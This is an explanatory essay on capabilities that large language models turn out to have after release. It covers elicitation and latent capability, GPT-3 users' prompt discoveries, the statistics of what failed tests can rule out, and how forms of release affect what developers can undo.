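# Capabilities discovered after a model's release, and what they mean for release decisions

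## What does it mean to discover a capability after release?

A capability is discovered after release when a released model turns out to be able to do something its developer had not seen when it decided to release the model. A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it is given. Its developer, usually a company but sometimes a research group, trains and tests the model before releasing it. Release can mean anything from opening a chat website to publishing the whole model for download. At that point, the developer knows about the model only what it has learned from its own use and testing, and people outside may later find that the model can do more. For example, OpenAI built GPT-3 and opened it to its first users in 2020, and they found abilities that OpenAI had not reported.

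Late discoveries matter because developers weigh benefits against harms when deciding whether to release a model, and they can reverse only some kinds of release. Not every new behaviour counts as a discovery, and telling which ones do takes a little knowledge of how models work.

### How a model is made and used

A developer begins with pre-training, which runs billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, through a network of simple calculating units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.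 Once training ends, ordinary use does not change the weights.

The model receives a prompt, which is all the text in front of it, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the product's maker. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling settings control this choice. At a low "temperature" the software nearly always picks a likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often, so the answers vary. A single wrong answer is one sample from the distribution the model has learned, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes that distribution from any particular sample.

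A pre-trained model, or base model, continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. As Lin explains, fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of them.

After release, most people use the model through other software. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools or memory, lets it make repeated attempts, or splits the task into steps. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access.

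### A capability and a test score

Researchers use the word "capability" loosely. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a model's capabilities as named behaviours, each with a measured value and a grade for the strength of the evidence. That suits an engineer choosing a model for an application, but it doesn't help someone asking what a test missed, because it leaves out unmeasured capabilities. To study late discoveries, we need a wider definition, in which a capability is something a model can do under at least one feasible way of using it, whether or not anyone has found that way.

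A score is then only evidence about a capability. *ECBD* (2024), a guide to designing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), notes that testers often cannot observe a capability directly and have to infer it. They test with one form of prompt, one sampling setting, one set of tools, a set number of attempts and one marking rule, and changing any of these can change the score. Lin describes two medical trials. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant, although GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases and marking scheme, but the doctor and model assessed each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy reached 82–85%, compared with 75% with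 conventional resources.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show a capability, through prompts, sampling settings, tools or fine-tuning. A latent capability is one that is already present in the trained weights but that no one has yet elicited. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test obtained from a model and what testers could obtain with more or better effort. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes the gap geometrically, with an inner region of observed behaviour that grows towards an outer boundary as elicitation improves. Nobody knows the size of the gap at the time of the test, because measuring it would require the better effort that the testers did not make. Some writers prefer "capability overhang"; *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses it for improvements after release that go well beyond what the first safety tests showed.

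Test scores can also be too high. The test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, and good results on tidy test problems often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. A low score may mean that the model lacks a capability, or that it has the capability but nobody invoked it correctly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists telling these two cases apart among the field's open problems.

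### Three ways a released model comes to do more

Somebody can change the input, the software around the model, or the weights.

Changing the input can reveal a capability that a model already had. The standard example is a prompt that gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, either by asking for them or by showing it a few worked solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results for PaLM, a Google model. On two sets of mathematical problems, this kind of prompt improved the version with 62 billion weights more than moving to the version with 540 billion did. The prompt required no training, although the longer answers took up to ten times as much computation per use. Because the weights did not change, the ability must already have been in them.

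Tools and search can give a model things its weights don't contain, such as today's news, exact arithmetic, or a thousand attempts at a problem with a check on each. AutoGPT, a scaffold from 2023, prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to list sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in memory and carry them out, with access to the internet. This doesn't change GPT-4's weights. For the same reason, Lin describes GeneGPT, which also uses tools, as a new system around an unchanged predictor. GeneGPT connected Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to public genetic databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

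WebGPT, the best-known early model with a web browser, is only partly a case of this kind, because both its surroundings and its weights changed. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a browser and also fine-tuned it on about 6,200 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training took roughly 0.01% as much compute (the amount of calculation) as pre-training.

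Fine-tuning a base model on instructions changes only its weights. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 demonstrations of people following instructions, then trained it further using a second model's predictions of which answers people prefer. The two steps took about 0.1% and 0.2% of the pre-training compute. Human judges strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it showed little or no improvement on many standard language tests.

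It is harder to say whether InstructGPT learned to follow instructions or only began to show an ability it already had. In the same comparison, a good prompt alone raised the judges' preference for GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did, so part of the ability was latent. Fine-tuning then raised it well beyond what the prompt achieved. Researchers have no agreed way to distinguish a new capability from a latent one, and *Foundational Challenges* raises the related worry that a heavily optimised elicitation procedure may itself teach the capability it was meant to reveal. For a release decision, this distinction matters less than how much compute the fine-tuning needs. If a fraction of one per cent of the original compute is enough, anyone with the weights and modest resources can do it, and the result belongs among the things the released model can feasibly do.

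Davidson and colleagues call all such techniques post-training enhancements, meaning anything that improves a model after its main training run without repeating that run. They propose comparing them by compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* on a test, and an enhancement raises the score to *p\**. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute *C′* to reach *p\**, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised that score as much as training with five times the compute would have. A gain on one test may not carry over to others, and the measure is meaningless for tasks a model cannot attempt at all without the enhancement, such as running laboratory equipment.

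### Two changes that resemble a discovery

Some capabilities appear only in larger models. When a developer trains a larger model that can do what a released model failed to do under every prompt anyone tried, this reveals nothing new about the released model, because the larger one has different weights from a different training run. This is easy to confuse with discovering a capability after release because size also affects how much there is to elicit. Step-by-step prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, and many enhancements start to work only above a certain size. A technique's failure on a small model therefore reveals little about whether it would work on a large one.

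The other change that can look like a capability discovered after release is a new version under an old name. Many customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The provider can point one API name at an updated model without telling anyone. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single version disagreed with itself when asked again at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, which are too low for chance variation between samples to explain changes this large.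 Chen and colleagues trace part of GPT-4's fall to a weaker response to requests for step-by-step working, so the model may have kept some of the capability even though the old prompt no longer elicited it.

Later cases show how hard such a swap is to see from outside. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5's results from August and October 2025 on a test of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly the reverse in October, under the same API name. An older model, ChatGPT-4o, barely changed between those dates. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5 every day where its knowledge ended. On six days in September 2026 the answer moved from January to the end of August, and on exactly those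 days the model's other responses also changed, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

A silently updated API model therefore does not fit any of the three ways of gaining capability, because the developer has replaced the model that people were studying. When someone notices a previously unseen ability in a hosted model, outsiders often cannot tell whether the original model already had it or the developer has substituted a different model. This uncertainty does not arise with downloaded weights, because the file stays the same.

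### Forms of release and what the developer can undo

Which of these changes outsiders can make depends on how they access the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four forms of access cover most of what matters for late discoveries.

| Form of release | What outsiders can change | What the developer can still undo |
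| --- | --- | --- |
| Private test: chosen testers use the model on the developer's servers | The prompt; tools or fine-tuning if the developer agrees | Nearly everything, including the plan to release |
| API access: customers use the model on the developer's servers | The prompt and the scaffold; the weights, where the developer offers fine-tuning | Individual accounts, usage limits, safeguards, the fine-tuning service, the model itself |
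| Weights on request: approved applicants download a copy | All three | Future approvals |
| Open weights: anyone may download a copy, under whatever licence | All three | Further downloads from sites that cooperate |

A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. If someone finds a dangerous use, the developer can respond for every user at once. The same control lets it replace the model without telling users. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) qualifies this control with the words "in theory", which is reasonable because a developer has to notice the abuse before it can respond. Closing an API also doesn't retrieve the outputs people have already collected. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, so some of a hosted model's abilities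 can remain in a smaller model after the host shuts the original down.

Solaiman calls approval of applicants an unreliable control for downloadable models, since researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot see a file change hands, though it is still a barrier. Open weights remove that barrier. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy still has it, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such a release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. They add that the largest open models require so much hardware and skill that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Open-weight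 models are usually not fully open source, because the developer keeps back the training data and code.

Three further terms come from attempts to deal with this asymmetry. A safety margin is an allowance for capability that people may find or add after testing. In practice, the developer sets the threshold for adding protections below the capability level it considers dangerous. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. It is a fairer measure than total risk, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can accumulate into a large one. Staged release makes a model available in steps, by model size or user group, so that the developer can learn from each step before taking the next. It works only while the developer controls the steps. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator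 Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

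## What did GPT-3's early users find that its makers had not reported?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and began letting selected people use it through an API the next month. The largest version had 175 billion weights, 116 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and did not yet offer fine-tuning, so these users could change only the prompt, the sampling settings and any software they put around the model. They got GPT-3 to do new things without training it further.

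OpenAI had already published a long paper of test results. It tested GPT-3 on each task with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) or several (few-shot), and did no further training. The teachers of Stanford CS324, a course on large language models, call the results mixed in their notes. GPT-3 was much better than earlier systems at predicting text, but on some tasks it did much worse than systems trained on large sets of labelled examples.

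Users published most of their discoveries on blogs and Twitter. They tended to show their best outputs and rarely counted failures, so the evidence is much stronger for some discoveries than for others.

### Web pages, sums and short stories

In July 2020 Sharif Shameem, a developer, described parts of a web page in plain English, and GPT-3 wrote the code for them in JSX, a form of JavaScript used to build web pages. One description asked for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10. Others produced a simple to-do list and a program that raised and lowered a bank balance. The code often ran as it was or needed small repairs, though nobody published a failure rate. Shameem also got GPT-3 to operate a web browser by dividing the job into smaller pieces. Other users found abilities that few people would have thought to test for, such as Harley Turan's finding that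 GPT-3 could match emoji with plausible colour codes, although it had learned only from text.

GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when users stopped asking for the answer straight away. In 2020 Zachary Robertson described leading it through a mathematical problem step by step in a conversation. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid did much the same in AI Dungeon, an online text game that ran on GPT-3, and sometimes got the model to try one answer after another until one fitted.

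This works because the network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, all the working must fit into a single pass through the network. When the model writes out an intermediate result, it can use that result to calculate later tokens, which splits a long problem into shorter steps.

A person who steers the conversation can also give away part of the solution, for example by choosing the next step or by stopping when the answer is right. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by adding a stock sentence after the question, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and letting GPT-3 write the rest. GPT-3 then showed its working, but the working could be wrong or unfinished. In one printed example, the question defines f(x) as x times x and asks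 for f(f(3)). GPT-3 wrote out some steps and arrived at 27, but the right answer is 81. In another, an SAT word-analogy question, it listed four sensible steps and never reached an answer. Reynolds and McDonell did not score the method on a full set of questions, though other researchers did later.

They also proposed a way of getting a final answer from a long reply. After each token, software would check the probability the model assigned to the words "Thus, the correct answer is" coming next. When that probability peaked, the software would insert the words, and the model would then have to give an answer.

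In *GPT-3*, a July 2020 post on his site arr.am, Arram Sabeti looked at how much the wording of a prompt mattered for fiction. He put one of four lines above an invented title, "They Come From The Earth", and an invented author. One line labeled the piece an award-winning short story, and another simply a short story. The third was a chatty note from someone who hoped readers would enjoy the story, and the last gave the source as fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writing. He published the first five stories for each line, leaving out four outputs that were not stories.

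Sabeti had ranked the four lines in advance by the quality he expected, and he thought the results matched. The "award-winning" stories had more polished sentences, and the fanfiction.net ones had more spelling and grammar mistakes. He was the only judge and knew which line had produced which story, so the comparison is weak evidence about quality. It does fit how a base model works, since pages labelled as amateur fiction in the training data usually contain amateur fiction. Researchers later found the same sensitivity to prompts in scored tests. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) describes surprisingly large differences in performance between prompts that seem to mean the same thing, such as those that differ only in capitalisation or in the order of their parts.

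### Gwern's advice on prompts, tokens and sampling

The most detailed advice came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had spent much of the previous year getting GPT-2 to write poetry. On 17 July 2020 he told other users on Twitter that GPT-3 had failed many times, but that in the great majority of cases he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. He concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

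He put most failures down to four causes: too little room for text, a badly written prompt, the way software divides text into tokens, and unlucky sampling. Users could not change GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens at once, but they could work on the other three causes.

To write a prompt, he imagined that a person had already written the text he wanted, then asked himself how that document would begin. To get a simple summary of a passage, he might write that his second-grader had asked what it meant. When he asked for a literary parody, GPT-3 kept drifting into one-line reviews of famous novels, so he wrote the first two or three sentences of the parody himself, and the model continued in the same style. He also advised leaving out irrelevant details, because human writers usually include a detail for a reason and the model will continue as though it mattered.

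One early user thought that much of GPT-3's weakness at arithmetic, anagrams and rhyme came from how its text is split up. GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of about 51,000, rather than as individual letters. The same number may be one token or several, and two words that rhyme may have no token in common. He found ways to reduce the problem for arithmetic and anagrams. Anagrams improved when he put a space between the letters, so that each letter always had the same token. Another user tested thousands of sums and found that writing the numbers with commas raised accuracy several-fold.

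Rhyming did not improve in the same way. He tried spacing out the letters, marking the rhymes and spelling the words phonetically, but GPT-3 still produced few rhymes beyond common pairs that it seemed to have memorised. He concluded that no prompt would fix this, because tokenisation had removed the information about sound from the training text.

He advised a low sampling temperature for questions with one right answer and a high one for fiction. The API could also generate several replies and keep the one the model gave the highest probability. This seemed to help with hard factual questions but often made poems worse, because the most probable poem tends to be repetitive or copied from memory.

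He was unusually open about how much output he discarded. He had read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but with GPT-3 he needed about five, sometimes only three. He compared using a half-working prompt to teaching a trick to a very clever cat, which performs it perfectly once and then ignores you. GPT-3 still has an ability that appears in one attempt out of five, but anyone who judges it from the published samples will overestimate the quality of its average output.

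His claim that most failures came from the prompt can be checked against Word in Context, a test on which OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 did no better than guessing. For each question, the model has to decide, yes or no, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, so guessing gets about half of the questions right. For example, the answer is no for "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors", which use two senses of "admit".

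On 1 August 2020 an API user ran the test with each question split into stages. One prompt, with worked examples, asked GPT-3 for another word or phrase for the shared word as used in each sentence. For "The company agrees to meet the cost of any repairs", it gave "pay" or "to cover". Another prompt attributed the two meanings to two people called Tom and Jerry and asked whether they were basically saying the same thing. GPT-3 answered 442 of 638 questions correctly (69%), including 72% of the nouns and 65% of the verbs. The user's notes also list a score of 67%, apparently from an earlier version scored on the same questions, so some of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to the test.

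A later check by a company that makes a writing tool gave a lower figure. Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, reran the test on the original version of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. He used a single prompt with ten worked examples that spelled out the two meanings. The model scored 60% when he wrote the examples as plain text, 57% as structured data and 55% as computer code. Without examples, it scored 47%. The title overstates the result, but guessing would rarely score above 54% on 638 questions, so the original model had some of the ability that OpenAI's test had missed.

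### Do examples teach a task or point to it?

OpenAI had found that GPT-3 usually scored higher with more examples in the prompt, and described the model as a few-shot learner, meaning one that picks up a task from a handful of examples. Reynolds and McDonell argued instead that GPT-3 had often already learned the task in pre-training, and that the examples mainly helped it identify which learned task to perform, which they called "task location". Translation illustrates their argument, because a few pairs of sentences cannot teach a model French vocabulary, so most of the knowledge has to come from the weights.

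They lacked the time and money to test many tasks, so they tested only French-to-English translation, on a standard set of sentences from a 2014 workshop. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human translation. They first reran OpenAI's prompt format with zero, one and ten examples, then tried two formats of their own.

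The "simple colon" prompt consists of the word "French", a colon and the French sentence, then a new line with the word "English" and another colon. The "master translator" prompt introduces the French phrase, states that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates it into English, and ends with a colon. In both formats, an English translation is almost the only natural way to continue the text, whereas a plain instruction to translate, followed by a French sentence, leaves other continuations open. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model often did not attempt a translation and instead wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks like those on a school worksheet.

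| Prompt | Model with 6.7 billion weights | Model with 13 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's published score, no examples | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 1 example | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's published score, 64 examples | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format rerun, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format rerun, 1 example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format rerun, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
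| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the 13-billion model, the simple colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's format scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. Changing the layout therefore raised the score more than adding ten examples. Adding one example to the simple colon prompt lowered its score to 27.6, and with ten it scored 33.4, about the same as with none. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model was treating the single example as the start of a story, so its subject carried over into the next translation.

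The results on the smaller model were less favorable to Reynolds and McDonell. The simple colon prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for OpenAI's format with ten examples, and only the master translator prompt still beat that format, by 1.4 points. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples are higher than any that Reynolds and McDonell obtained on either model. They could not rerun that condition because the API did not allow prompts that long.

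Their baseline is also doubtful, because their reruns with one example scored seven to ten points below OpenAI's published results for the same format. They suggested that OpenAI might have changed the API since, or used unreported settings. On the 13-billion model, the simple colon prompt beat OpenAI's published one-example score of 31.4 by only 1.9 points. They also had to infer the sizes of the two models, which OpenAI sold as Babbage and Curie, and their table has no scores for the 175-billion model. They reported that simple format changes also improved many of GPT-3's worst zero-shot results on other tasks, especially question answering, but gave no figures.

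The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's zero-shot scores understated how well these models could translate without examples. It is weaker evidence that examples teach the model nothing. If examples only help the model identify a task it can already do, a prompt that identifies the task perfectly should work as well as 64 examples, and neither of Reynolds and McDonell's prompts did. They expected the gap to narrow or close if they excluded replies in which the model had not attempted a translation, but they did not run that analysis.

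The idea that prompts only locate abilities the model already has cannot explain everything either. One of OpenAI's own demonstrations gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. The definition cannot have been in the training data, so it must have come from the prompt, though the general skill of using a word according to its definition was already in the weights. Prompts often both locate an ability and supply new information, which matters when someone asks whether a tester found an ability or put it there.

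### What OpenAI already knew

Users in 2020 never altered GPT-3's weights, so the abilities they found were already in the model, apart from anything the users supplied themselves, such as a hint in a dialogue. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI knew about these abilities, because a company may know more than it publishes.

The most direct evidence comes from Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to help found Anthropic, a rival developer. People often quote his remark that some of a model's abilities stay hidden until a million people have it. The Day's February 2023 story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, reports that he said this at a conference on generative AI that week. Andy Matuschak's notes, *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (2023), reproduce the passage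 in full.

After GPT-3's release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that OpenAI had found other unexpected abilities during training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python. He worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

He was looking back more than two years. The story does not identify the user, but the description fits Shameem's demonstration. The "million people" is a figure of speech, since OpenAI had let in only selected users when Shameem posted his demonstration. The model's ability to write JavaScript came to light because someone with access wanted web pages and tried using the model to make them.

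The finds therefore differ in how much they added to what OpenAI knew or had published.

| Find | What OpenAI already knew or had published | What users added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages from plain descriptions | GPT-3 could write Python, and OpenAI advertised code completion when it opened the API | Working JavaScript page code, which Amodei said was news to OpenAI |
| Arithmetic in steps | Scores for answers given at once | A method that solved problems GPT-3 otherwise got wrong, with no overall score |
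| Fiction under different opening lines | GPT-3 could write news articles, which OpenAI had tested on human readers | Evidence that one line could change the style and quality of a story |
| Word in Context | A score no better than guessing | 69% in 2020, and 60% in Brockman's rerun |
| French-to-English translation | A BLEU score of 38.3 with 64 examples on the 13-billion model | About 33 on the same model with no examples |

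The Word in Context result is the clearest discovery in the table. OpenAI had tested for it and reported that GPT-3 failed, but a user later got the same model to score well above chance. The web code was new to OpenAI, according to Amodei, but it extended an ability the company had already seen in another programming language.

Translation was hardly a discovery, since OpenAI had published a higher score than any that Reynolds and McDonell obtained. Its researchers had been watching this ability for some time. In an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, Amodei recalled giving an earlier model five English-to-French translations and a sixth sentence in English, which it translated into French. The translation was terrible, and he said other people saw only a bot that translated badly, but he and his colleagues were amazed that the model had followed the pattern.

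## Can testing ever show that a model lacks a capability?

Gwern argued in July 2020 that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If that is right, a developer cannot justifiably report that a model lacks an ability, however long it tests the model.

Testing cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every prompt and setting. A success shows that at least one way of using the model works, but a failure shows only that one prompt, with one group of settings, did not work on that attempt. The number of possible ten-token prompts for GPT-3 has 48 digits, and prompts can be far longer. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Arram Sabeti made the same point on arr.am, writing that a failure proves only "that your prompt didn't work".

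Gwern compared testing a model to testing a child's intelligence. A child can't get a top score by accident, but can easily get a low one if they dislike the examiner. Language models can also fail at things they can do because of how they are trained. The blogger nost (2021) explained this in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished essay that nost no longer fully endorses. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, and people who make mistakes wrote much of the training text. A good predictor therefore has to reproduce the mistakes a writer would make, even when it could give the right answer.

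### How much a run of failures rules out

If a certain prompt gets a model to do something once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a test team that makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of never seeing it happen. If users then make a million attempts after release, they will get about 1,000 successes.

A tester who sees no successes in *n* attempts doesn't know the true success rate, but can calculate the highest plausible rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is the rate *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or about 3/*n*.

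| Attempts, all failures | Chance of this if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest plausible rate (95% bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 74% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Effectively zero | 3 in 1,000,000 |

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the tester can say with some confidence that its success rate is below 1 in 100. The true rate in this example is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of that limit. A rate just under the limit would produce nearly 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

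The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, and it covers only the kind of prompt the tester used. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so 300 attempts with one prompt amount to one attempt. Changing the prompt matters even more. If one of 100 prompt styles works half the time and the others never work, a tester who picks one style at random and uses it for all 300 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing a success. Making three attempts with each style raises that chance to 87.5%.

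Real models can have abilities that show up in only a small share of attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of OpenAI models further trained on public code. The researchers wrote 164 programming problems and ran each answer against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right output. The version with 12 billion weights solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to be correct. So a test that allowed one attempt would have missed the model's ability to solve about 41% of the problems.

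One problem required the model to undo a simple scrambling of the letters in a string. Codex solved it once in 200 attempts. At that success rate, 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time. For a smaller version of Codex, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts, because varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. Tuning the settings for the best single answer can therefore make rare successes harder to detect.

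### The dispute over GPT-3's common sense

The best-known attempt to show what GPT-3 could not do was *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a 2020 MIT Technology Review article by Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there. They gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories and judged whether its continuations made sense. In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw.

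OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 runs and explains how Marcus and Davis chose the prompts. They first tried the prompts in AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly. Summers-Stay was therefore re-testing AI Dungeon's failures on GPT-3 itself. Marcus and Davis judged 71 of his runs successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed.

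Gwern took this as support for his side, since about half of the failures had gone away once someone used the model directly. Selection alone would produce some of that improvement, because a prompt that failed once through bad luck will often succeed on a second attempt. Marcus and Davis call the totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, and the list contains near-duplicates.

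Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7 with some other settings changed. For at least two of the six failures that the article printed, GPT-3 succeeded under the other settings. In one, at 0.7, it had the host take the dining table apart, which Marcus and Davis accepted. In the other, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the run at 0.7 turned to the founding of a cremation association, but at zero the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which they also accepted. GPT-3 failed on the grape juice story under both settings.

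Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reword the prompts, and they printed one such rewording. The new prompt included an explanation that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, followed by the story and two possible answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

That reply is right about reliability, but it doesn't refute Gwern's point. He was asking whether any prompt works, while Marcus and Davis were asking whether a user can trust the model. Their question matters to someone who wants advice on mixing drinks, but a developer who fears that one determined person will find the working prompt needs the answer to Gwern's. Marcus and Davis also concluded that GPT-3 has no sense at all of how words relate to the world, which a list of failures cannot establish.

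In 2022, Scott Alexander replied to Marcus in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, arguing that larger models overcome such errors. He reran six of the prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 on the newer version, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who re-tests only the failures can find improvement but never deterioration. They ran 80 examples, nearly their whole set, on the newer version and judged half of the answers successes, up from 45% in 2020. Failures fell from 45% to 40%, and the share of flawed answers stayed at 10%.

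A five-point difference on samples this small could easily be chance. The 2022 model also failed some questions that the 2020 model had answered correctly. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two left and three joined, the 2020 model correctly answered seven and the 2022 model answered five. Davis and Marcus did find the newer model's answers less bizarre and its remaining errors subtler.

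The 2022 runs have a more basic weakness as evidence of late discovery, because OpenAI had changed the model. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a question that had once drawn nonsense about corn, krill and North Korean mobile phones but now got the same sensible answer every time. The title hints that OpenAI had intervened. Whatever the reason, a success in 2022 doesn't show that the 2020 model had the ability.

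### Does the rule make claims of ability unfalsifiable?

Strictly speaking, no finite number of failures can prove that a model lacks a capability. "GPT-3 can do this" means that at least one prompt works, so one success confirms it, while any failure might be due to the prompt. It is therefore reasonable to expect anyone who says a model has an ability to produce a prompt that shows it. Until someone does, the ability is unproven, but the model may still have it.

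Gwern allowed exceptions to his rule. He asked critics whether they had tried several approaches, checked the settings and looked at where the answers went wrong. Once he had ruled out the usual causes of failure, he was willing to consider that the model could not do the task.

A tester can also make a claim that another team can try to disprove, by specifying how much skill and time goes into looking for a prompt that works. For example, the tester might claim that no prompt a skilled person finds in a week will succeed more than once in 100 attempts. This is weaker than claiming that the model cannot do the task, but it is closer to what a release decision needs, since the people who might misuse a model also have limited time and skill.

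### What a success leaves open

The other half of Gwern's rule, that a success shows a capability is present, also needs some care. Random typing will eventually produce a correct answer to any question, so successes count only if they come much more often than chance would allow. Marcus and Davis offered GPT-3 two answers to the grape juice question, so guessing would have been right half the time. The obvious control is to put bleach into the same prompt and see whether the answer changes.

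The original runs show why such a control matters. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 sent the drinker to hospital after bleach, after suntan lotion and after a lubricant, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. But it also killed the drinker after grape juice, so the three successes are poor evidence that GPT-3 knew anything about bleach. They fit the article's explanation that stories about people who drink something they can't smell tend to end badly.

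A success can also come from the person writing the prompt. One user asked AI Dungeon 20 times how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each. It usually answered four. The user stopped when it wrote that there were four cookies, "so the answer is 8". Knowing the answer, the user could pick out the correct response, and a small number is easy to hit by luck. nost argued that after enough work on a prompt, the tester is evaluating a human and a machine together.

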